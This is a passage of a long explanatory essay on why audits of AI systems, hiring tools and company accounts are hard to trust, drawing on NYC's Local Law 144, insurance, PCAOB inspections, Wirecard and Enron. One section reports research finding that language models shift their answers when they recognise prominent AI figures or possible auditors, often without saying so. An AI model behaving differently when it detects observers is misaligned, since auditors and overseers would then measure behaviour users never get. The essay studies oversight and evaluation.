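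These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that it didn't need one. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the city's labour market.

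Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that employers had paid for a bias audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest a financial reason. At 1,500 dollars a day, the penalty for one continuing violation is at most 547,500 dollars a year, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a larger claim. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market fail that test. These employers did buy detection, as the market reply predicts, but they withheld the results from the applicants whom the law was meant to inform.

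Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all such software. Employers did publish some bad results, since 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. But the researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires an audit every year.

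Many of the audits could not have detected much. About one report in six used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, and at least one auditor invented applicants' scores with a random-number function. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could actually have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group a ratio described, and 28 per cent could have been if those applicants resembled the known ones.

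A careless auditor could produce such a report without breaking the law. The rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An employer that only wants to satisfy the law can choose the cheapest option for each.

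### The Comptroller's audit and what has changed since

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, judged the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The department had also relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

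Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, even if complaint calls get through, because rejected applicants rarely know that software made the difference, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and seldom used it.

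The department accepted most of the criticism. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account matches the law firms' summaries.

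The department has since become more aggressive. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner at the start of 2026, and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and mentions a new division for research and data analysis. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine promised in a speech in autumn 2026 to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

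More inspectors may well increase the number of posted audits, but they can't make employers publish what the law doesn't require, and whether the law applies still depends on facts inside the company. Not all other governments have copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose that they use such tools but not to audit them, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

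The law led some employers to stop using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A count of audits doesn't show this effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools may have protected some applicants from biased software, but it left them with human recruiters, whose biases no law requires anyone to measure.

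### Customers and investors

Business customers ought to be better placed than job applicants to demand a proper audit, since they sign contracts and can go to a competitor. Reports posted under Local Law 144 provide some evidence about these customers, because most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same results in reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers. The law allows this, because an auditor may pool data from several employers that use a tool, but readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

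An employer that wanted to know whether a tool treated its applicants fairly would need figures for those applicants, particularly because employers set different cut-off scores. Some employers may have received such figures privately. But the public reports seem to have been bought by customers who wanted to meet a legal requirement at a reasonable price.

Business customers also have limited reason to protect outsiders. A bank that buys an AI system to screen loan applications will insist on evidence that the system predicts defaults, because defaults cost the bank money. When the system wrongly rejects an applicant, the bank loses only the profit on that loan. Investors are in much the same position. In the example that opened this section, a failure takes 10m off the company's value, so a shareholder who insisted on the review would be spending 1m to save 0.4m.

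### Insurers

Insurers look more promising, because they pay when something goes wrong. CSIS describes how they have made other technologies safer. American fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. It and a similar body write model codes that most state and local governments have adopted. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

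Most insurers have so far moved towards excluding AI losses. In April 2026 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and liability insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most existing policies still cover AI because they predate its wide use by companies and don't mention it. Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, but CSIS thinks exclusions could be normal by the next round of renewals. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no reason to ask for an AI audit.

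Insurers don't know which models a client runs, what it uses them for, or whether the controls it describes exist. Suppose half of an insurer's clients are careful and have expected losses of 0.1m a year, while the other half are careless and have expected losses of 0.5m. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it must charge everyone at least 0.3m to cover its expected losses. The careful clients may then leave, and those who remain will cost the insurer 0.5m each. Insured clients may also become careless because the insurer will pay for their losses.

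A reliable audit would help with both problems, which is why the market reply relies so heavily on insurers. But insurers are reluctant to offer cover until reliable audits exist, and firms have less reason to buy such audits until cover depends on them.

Exclusions support the market reply in one way, by making reviews worth more to firms. A firm insured against the whole 10m loss has little financial reason to buy a review unless it lowers the premium. If the policy excludes the loss, the firm bears it, and a review is again worth 0.4m to the firm. But neither the firm nor an insurer has to account for the 90m loss to outsiders who can't claim it. An insurer covers what its client may have to pay, so at best it demands as much checking as a well-informed client with enough money to pay every valid claim.

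A few specialist insurers offer cover for AI and ask questions first. In June 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters require clients to explain how they govern AI before offering cover. These policies pay out at most 25 to 50 million dollars per client, while some lawsuits run into billions. OpenAI reportedly has only about 300 million dollars of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a 1.5 billion dollar settlement out of its own funds. Insurers therefore have the least at stake, relative to the possible harm, in the companies whose failures could do the most damage. Insurers also normally rely on premiums from clients without losses to pay other clients' claims, and they fear that a fault in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of clients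 in the same week.

Most people in the industry look to cyber insurance as the precedent. Insurers began excluding losses from cyberattacks from ordinary policies in the late 1990s, and specialists later sold separate cover. According to CSIS, insurers' questionnaires, and later some outside assessments, became the checklist that companies followed for computer security. But the market took about 20 years to mature and, according to the paper, never developed the verification that would have let insurers make clients safer rather than only charge them for the risk. A questionnaire is closer to the 0.05m certificate than to the 0.35m review. It may still do some good, since a company asked about backups may start making them.

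Where insurers have raised standards most, governments often helped by making the insurance or the standards compulsory. Massachusetts required car owners to carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. Fire codes have legal force only once a state or city enacts them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do something similar when they buy AI, by demanding audits and explicit AI insurance from the companies that build the most capable systems. A government could then ask for as much checking as the public needs, but the demand would come from a political decision rather than the firms' own interest in being checked.

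## Whether anyone can tell a good audit from a bad one

A government that requires an audit still has to judge whether the auditor did the work properly. Suppose a firm pays 0.35m for a review and the reviewer reports no serious faults. Either the software has none or the reviewer missed them, and the report reads the same in both cases. A report that lists ten faults at least shows that the reviewer examined the software. Clients therefore have the most trouble judging an auditor who gives them the clean result they hoped for.

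### Goods that buyers can't judge

Economists call such a service a *credence good*, meaning that the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973, and one of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterward whether or not the appendix was diseased, and has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

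Sellers of credence goods can do too little, do too much, or charge for work they never did. In a 2006 survey of the research, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer showed that, under some further assumptions, competing sellers will provide the right treatment if there is either *liability* or *verifiability*. Liability means that a seller who does too little has to make good the loss. Verifiability means that buyers can see which treatment they received, even if they can't tell whether they needed it. With verifiability, sellers do best by earning the same margin on every treatment, which leaves them no reason to recommend the wrong one.

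AI audits usually meet neither condition. The client sees the report but few of the tests behind it, and other readers see even less. As for liability, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with professional AI assessors, the question of who pays when an approved system causes harm is almost entirely unresolved.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested the theory in 2011 in an experiment with 936 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers of a credence good. Liability made the market work much better, but verifiability and letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. This counts against the market reply, which depends on competition rewarding good auditors. However, the participants played for small sums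 in a short session, whereas an audit firm may have decades of business to protect.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars explains how careful sellers can disappear from a market where buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a careful review costs 0.35m and is worth 0.5m to the client, while a quick scan costs 0.05m and is worth 0.05m. If half the reviews on sale are really scans and clients can't tell which, a sensible client will pay no more than the average value, 0.275m. Careful reviewers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only scans remain. Careful reviewers can survive only if at least two thirds of the reviews on sale are careful. Even then, any of them could keep an extra 0.30m by secretly running a scan instead.

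In this example, every client wants the careful review and would gain 0.15m from it. So making firms care more about safety would not help unless they could also tell which reviewers were careful.

### Finding a breach and reporting it

The standard definition of audit quality, which Linda DeAngelo proposed in 1981, is the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This equals the chance of discovering the breach multiplied by the chance of reporting it once discovered.

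Suppose 100 clients each have a serious breach. Auditor A finds 80 of the breaches but reports only half of them, so readers learn of 40. Auditor B finds 50 but reports four fifths of them, so readers again learn of 40.

The two auditors need different remedies. Better tools would do little for Auditor A, which would report only 50 breaches even if it found all 100. It would report 80 if it disclosed everything it already finds. Auditor B would report only 50 if it disclosed everything, but better tools and access could raise that figure to 80. A regulator who knew only that both auditors scored 0.4 might easily choose the wrong remedy for each, spending money on training for Auditor A and independence rules for Auditor B.

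Someone who opened the auditors' files could tell them apart, because Auditor A's would contain 40 breaches that never reached a report and Auditor B's only ten. People who see only the reports have to wait for scandals, when unreported breaches become public. Suppose one client in ten has a serious breach, and one unreported breach in five eventually becomes public. An auditor with a quality of 0.4 and 100 clients will leave six breaches unreported in a year's audits, of which an average of 1.2 will become public. An auditor with a quality of 0.8 and as many clients will leave two unreported, of which an average of 0.4 will become public. If scandals occur independently, the worse auditor will have no more scandals than the better one about 43 per cent of the time.

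Ten years of results would distinguish the two firms fairly well. By then, though, both might employ different people, and any AI systems they had audited would have changed many times.

DeAngelo's definition also refers to what the market believes about an auditor, and those beliefs may be wrong. She thought the market could use an auditor's size as a guide, because an auditor with many clients has more to lose if one of them is found to have bought its silence.

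### The argument from reputation

Lawyers have made a broader version of DeAngelo's point. In 1986 Reinier Kraakman analysed *gatekeepers*, private parties such as auditors who can block misconduct by refusing to cooperate with a client. A gatekeeper gains less from a client's fraud than the client does, and may lose more if the fraud comes out, because its other clients are paying for its reputation. So it has a reason to refuse even if no regulator is watching.

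An American appeals court relied on this reasoning in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990). Investors had accused the auditors of Continental Illinois, a bank that the government rescued in 1984, of helping it conceal bad loans. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that two years' audit fees were far less than the auditors would lose if people thought they would cover up a client's fraud. He reasoned that helping the bank would have been irrational, and the court upheld the dismissal of the case.

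The argument depends on the chance of exposure, which Easterbrook did not estimate. If an auditor's silence would keep a client worth 50m in future fees, and exposure would cost the auditor 1,000m in other business, silence loses money on average only if the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent. An audit is a credence good, so nobody can assume the chance is that high. Reputation can discipline auditors whose failures are usually discovered, but it can't do much to help people discover them.

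Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, describes several other conditions that can fail, drawing on the legal scholars John Coffee and Frank Partnoy among others. One client's fees may outweigh the value of the auditor's wider reputation. The decision-makers' interests may also differ from their firm's, since a partner whose career depends on one client could suffer more from upsetting it than from damage to a firm with thousands of partners. An auditor that expects to leave the business soon has little future income to protect. A good reputation may also earn an auditor least in a boom, when investors hardly care who signed the accounts and companies are most tempted to exaggerate.

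Coffee and Partnoy disagree about what should support reputation. Coffee would hold auditors liable for negligence and otherwise rely on public oversight. Partnoy favours a modified form of strict liability, under which gatekeepers would pay for harm up to a limit, even without proof of negligence. His proposal is close to the liability condition that worked best in the experiment. But Langenbucher argues that the proposal was designed for financial markets and does not suit AI auditing, where the rules are still changing.

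Her survey of who sells AI audits suggests a further weakness. Some sellers are established accounting firms, whose reputation comes from a different kind of work. Others are small new companies, often specialists in one technical question or one law. By DeAngelo's reasoning, the new companies have little to lose if a poor audit is discovered, but losing a client could hurt them badly.

### What inspectors find in the files

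Financial auditing offers some evidence on how often auditors fall short without their readers knowing. Since the early 2000s, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation created by Congress, has inspected the files of firms that audit companies listed in America. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) defines this as a failure serious enough that the auditor signed the report without sufficient evidence for the opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct.

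The table below shows the rates by year of inspection. Most of the rates appear in CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025), Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80 per cent of the value of America's listed companies.

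| Year inspected | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The table covers only inspected audits, and an average audit is probably better than it suggests. Inspectors choose many files because they look risky and others at random or for variety, and they concentrate on the hardest parts of each. The mix of firms also changes from year to year, because the PCAOB inspects smaller firms only once every three years. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from the audit profession's own association, adds that inspection reports are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

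Inspectors found in 2023 that nearly half of the audits they examined lacked the evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Investors who read those opinions had no way to tell them from properly supported ones.

Clients can learn something from an auditor's name. According to Jha, the 2025 deficiency rate was 8 per cent for the Big Four and 58 per cent for foreign firms that belonged to no global network. DeAngelo was therefore right that size is a rough guide, but it is a poor one for choosing between two large firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the 2023 rates as 37 per cent for EY and 18 per cent for PwC. BDO, which belongs to a global network and audits more than 100 listed companies, had a rate of 86 per cent that year. Clients could learn of these differences only because inspectors examined the files and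 published their findings.

The latest figures raise the question of who can judge the inspectors. The Big Four's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20 to 8 per cent in one year, and EY's fell from 28 to 5. EY credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that a fall this large across the four firms would occur by chance only once in 14,000 times. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent.

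The other explanation is that the inspectors became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four firms' reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but calls this speculation about a confidential process. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October 2026 that the organisation was still working out what had produced the results. Better audits and more lenient inspections would both lower the published rate, and outsiders can't yet tell how much each contributed.

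British results were also poor for several years. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which inspects auditors there, found that 29 of the 88 audits it examined at the seven largest firms in 2019/20 (33 per cent) needed more than limited improvements. The share had fallen to 23 per cent by 2022/23. The FRC also chooses files partly for risk, and it grades them on its own scale, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the American ones. The recent American improvement is not universal. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* covers a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, and even in the PCAOB's figures for 2025, the rate for foreign members of the global networks rose from 24 to 26 per cent.

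### Wirecard

An inspector who looks at a few dozen of a firm's audits each year can easily miss a disastrous one. EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade and repeatedly gave its accounts a clean opinion. In 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and at its peak investors valued it at about 24bn euros. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that 1.9bn euros of cash existed. Wirecard had claimed that two banks in the Philippines held the money, but both said the documents showing this were false. Wirecard then admitted the cash probably did not exist and filed for insolvency the same week.

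An auditor normally checks a cash balance by asking the bank. The *Financial Times* reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not get direct confirmation from a bank in Singapore where Wirecard claimed to hold up to 1bn euros. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly managed the accounts. EY said that people in several countries had taken part in an elaborate fraud to deceive it.

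It is hard to tell from outside whether EY was poor at finding problems or poor at acting on them. Its Wirecard audits look mainly like a failure to discover the breach, but the newspaper also reported that an EY employee had warned of possible fraud at the company in 2016.

The *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and some investors were betting that its shares would fall. In 2019 the German financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned new bets of that kind and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard's clean audit opinions gave its defenders an easy answer to critics. A bad audit can therefore do more harm than no audit, because it makes other people's correct suspicions less believable.

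In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY 500,000 euros, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients, and fined five individual auditors between 23,000 and 300,000 euros. EY's reputation in Germany suffered, and it lost business there, including the audit of Commerzbank. But its worldwide revenue grew from 37.2bn dollars in the year to June 2020 to 49.4bn in the year to June 2023. This suggests that Easterbrook overestimated how much a very large firm has to fear from one bad client, though it doesn't prove that clients ignored the scandal, because German audits produce only a small part of EY's revenue.

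### AI audits without agreed criteria

Accountants agree on how to check a bank balance, so anyone who reads about Wirecard can see what EY should have done. AI auditors have no comparable rules. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that in every job she has to help the client define good performance. In one, a carmaker worried that an AI assistant might distract drivers. No standard test for that existed, so her company had to devise one.

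A test designed for one client may suit that client well, but it gives outsiders little to compare, since another auditor might have used a different test and passed a worse system. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, pointed out that "AI audit" can mean either a review of a company's procedures or a measurement of bias in its software. Shea Brown, who heads the audit firm BABL AI, said of clients, "They can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." Both sell these services and might gain from credentials that kept weaker competitors out, but they are also admitting that their own customers can't judge them.

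Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for *Going pro?* and found a little more agreement. Most thought an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each is needed and how to apply it.

The lack of criteria matters most for the companies that build the most capable systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside these companies and confirm that they were slowing down development. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of this kind. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that having a million documents leaves them no better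 off than having none. He also wants the audit team to include someone with matching expertise for every role on the development team. Someone who reads the final report could hardly check whether the auditors had that access or expertise.

Amodei would let the evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic could remove passages that were security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Readers could not tell from a gap in the text which kind of passage had been removed.

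Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, called AI Assurance Levels, that would at least show how deep an audit went. They recommend the lowest level, AAL-1, as a starting point for the most capable AI systems generally, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole company instead of a single system. Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to state the scope, level and reasoning in a standard format, and their conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

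This would make audits easier to verify, since a customer could at least see which service the auditor claimed to have provided. Somebody would still have to check that an "AAL-2" audit involved AAL-2 work. And because AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still out of reach, even an auditor who labeled the work honestly could not rule out serious deception by the company.

### Models that recognise who is asking

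Unlike a bank balance, an AI model's answers may depend on who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, published by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues in August 2026, describes experiments by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that tested for this. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks for each of 280 users, along with the user's name, email address and occupation. The users were split equally between well-known people in AI, invented colleagues with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chances of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

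Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users that it would act as it had predicted. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The changes were much larger with some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the test on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 were less confident about their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

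Claude's answers to the invented colleagues changed in the same direction, though by less. An unknown auditor might therefore affect the results just by using an email address from a known AI organisation. Some older models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they knew who the user was, which gave auditors a warning. One named the user in 64 per cent of cases. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3 per cent, but still changed their behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, naming the user in 63 per cent.

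These findings don't show that a dangerous model has fooled an auditor. The average effects were small, Claude refused requests from well-known people about as often as anyone else's, and the researchers saw nothing obviously harmful. But an auditor who follows every procedure may still measure behaviour that ordinary users won't get, and neither the auditor nor the client would notice.

Hiding an auditor's identity takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it may not be enough, because models can sometimes identify people from their files or writing style. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors should find ways to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

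### How other trades solved the problem

People buy many things whose quality they can't judge. Most can't test a toaster's wiring, but they can look for the mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that tests products for safety. Fathom points out that testing, inspection and certification is now a global industry worth more than $400bn. On this view, AI audits are hard to judge mainly because the trade is young, and standards and accreditation will let buyers choose a good audit as easily as they choose a safe toaster.

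The system works because the buyer only has to recognise a mark. A published standard lists the tests that a toaster must pass, a laboratory runs them, and another body examines the laboratory. A customer for an AI audit could also rely on a mark if an accreditor had already checked the auditor's competence, which is why Brown would create accreditation before anything else.

A toaster safety test is easier to check than an AI audit. A rival laboratory, a journalist or a competitor can buy the same model in a shop and repeat the test, so a laboratory that approves dangerous toasters risks exposure. Repeating an AI audit may require confidential records and the company's permission, and by then the company may have updated the system. Fathom accepts this difference and expects the institutions of older trades to carry over to AI better than their technical methods.

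Some practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also thought that standards can narrow an audit to whatever the standard mentions. In New York, for example, even the auditor who invented applicants' scores could calculate the ratio the city required. A standard helps people tell good audits from bad ones only if it covers what matters and somebody checks that the auditor followed it.

Accountants had detailed standards and professional licences for decades before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board existed, and the large firms reviewed one another's quality controls. In January 2002, weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave a favourable review to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Investors got regular public figures on deficient audits only after Congress gave inspectors the power to examine audit files and required them to publish reports.

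A private body could try to do the same for AI. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audits and auditors, and to publish the results. Such ratings could make good auditors easier to recognise and therefore better paid. But published ratings are a public good, so each client would rather let others pay. A large insurer might gain enough to pay for the whole study, but auditors with the most to hide would be least likely to let it read their files.

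## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor

Under the *auditee-pays model*, the audited organisation chooses the auditor and pays its fee. The auditor must then report truthfully to outsiders about a customer that decides whether to hire it again. The honesty premise is the assumption that this arrangement does not change what the auditor reports. If auditors were publicly rated, a firm with something to hide could also use the ratings to see which ones to avoid.

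### How payment can change a finding

The simplest influence is fear of losing the client. The specialist with twenty clients charges each of them 0.35m a year and spends 0.1m of that on reviewers' time, so losing one client costs it 0.25m a year. If the client would otherwise have stayed for eight years, the loss comes to 2m. If reporting a serious fault makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, an honest report costs the specialist 0.6m on average, well over a year's fee. If a third party had assigned the specialist to this client for one year only, an honest report would have cost it nothing.

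In 1982 Chee Chow and Steven Rice found that American companies changed auditors more often after receiving a qualified opinion. In 2000 Clive Lennox estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if each had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors, which implies that their actual decisions helped them get clean reports.

An auditor that also sells consulting to the client has more to lose by displeasing it. John Coffee has pointed out that the client can also punish the auditor more quietly, because a listed company must announce that it has dismissed its auditor but can cancel a consulting project without telling anyone. The auditor may also be checking accounts that follow its own advice. But research on consulting fees is mixed. In 2002, Mark DeFond and two colleagues found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less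 willing to warn that a client might fail. The same year, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditors.

Individual auditors may also hope to work for the client one day. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They reported in 2016 that these analysts tended to rate their future employers more generously before they moved.

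Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued in 2006 that deliberate corruption is only a small part of the problem, and that the larger part is what they call "moral seduction". An auditor who wants to keep a client reads ambiguous evidence in the client's favour without noticing. Each small concession makes the next harder to refuse, because refusing it would mean admitting that last year's clean report was wrong.

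Some experiments support them. In one that Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein described in 2002, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they had been hired by a different company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, although the client was imaginary and paid them nothing. In another, volunteers played the auditor of either the buyer or the seller of a company. Their private estimates of the company's value still favoured the side they had worked for, even though the researchers offered them money for accuracy.

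These auditors did not think they were lying, so threatening to punish liars would probably have changed little. The experiments can't show how large the bias is in a real audit, where colleagues review the file and investors may sue. But the bias depends on ambiguity, and AI audits are often ambiguous because there are few agreed criteria.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

All of these influences were present at Enron, a Houston energy company that Arthur Andersen had audited since Enron was formed in 1985. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52m, $25m for the audit and $27m for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks that a company makes on itself. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had previously worked for Andersen.

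Enron moved debts and doubtful investments into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them and made millions from their dealings with Enron. The accounting rules of the time allowed a company to leave out such a partnership if, among other things, independent investors had put up at least 3 per cent of the capital. Some of Enron's partnerships failed this test. An investigation by Enron's board found that its auditor, Andersen, had charged 5.7m dollars for advice on the transactions involving Fastow's partnerships and another called Chewco. Andersen then approved accounts that depended on those transactions.

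In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email summarising the meeting, they talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and the aggressiveness of Enron's accounting, and noted that fees from Enron could reach $100m a year. They decided to keep the client. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods. A few weeks after the meeting, Andersen took him off Enron's work after Enron complained about him.

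Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had hidden from the firm a side agreement showing that Chewco failed the 3 per cent test. But Andersen's partners knew enough to be worried, and the firm still gave investors a clean opinion. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen failed at least partly in reporting, which better tools for finding problems would not have fixed.

In October 2001 Enron announced a large loss, and in November it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600m. It went bankrupt on 2 December. Andersen's Houston staff had meanwhile shredded large quantities of Enron documents, stopping only after the Securities and Exchange Commission sent a subpoena. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury badly, but by then Andersen had collapsed.

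This is hard to reconcile with Judge Easterbrook's view that an auditor would be irrational to risk its name for one client. Enron's fees were a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about 9bn dollars a year, but they mattered a great deal to the people who made the decisions. The accounting scholar Jere Francis calculated that Enron provided about 2 per cent of Andersen's fees from listed American clients, and more than 35 per cent of those fees in the Houston office.

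Andersen had also had a warning in June 2001, when it paid a penalty of 7m dollars over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits by more than 1bn dollars. According to the SEC, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer the company had until 1997 was a former Andersen auditor. Waste Management had capped the fee for its main audit but let Andersen earn more from special projects. Between 1991 and 1997 its headquarters paid Andersen 7.5m dollars for audits and 11.8m for other services.

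Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, including internal auditing and the design of financial systems. They may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees. That committee, which must consist of independent directors, now hires, pays and oversees the auditor, which managers had often done before. The lead partner must step aside after five years, and a member of the audit team who wants to become the client's finance chief must usually wait a year. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audits.

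These rules deal with consulting and job offers more thoroughly than with the auditor's fear of losing the client, and the company under audit still pays the fee. Independent directors care more about accurate accounts than a finance chief with a bonus at stake does, but they still represent the company's shareholders, who may not want bad news published just before they sell.

### An experiment in Gujarat

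No one can know what Andersen would have reported if someone else had chosen and paid it. The best evidence on whether such a change affects what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for some auditors but not for others. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

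Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since the 1990s. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who measured pollution in the air and wastewater and sent the readings to the state regulator. The regulator certified auditors and could revoke their certification.

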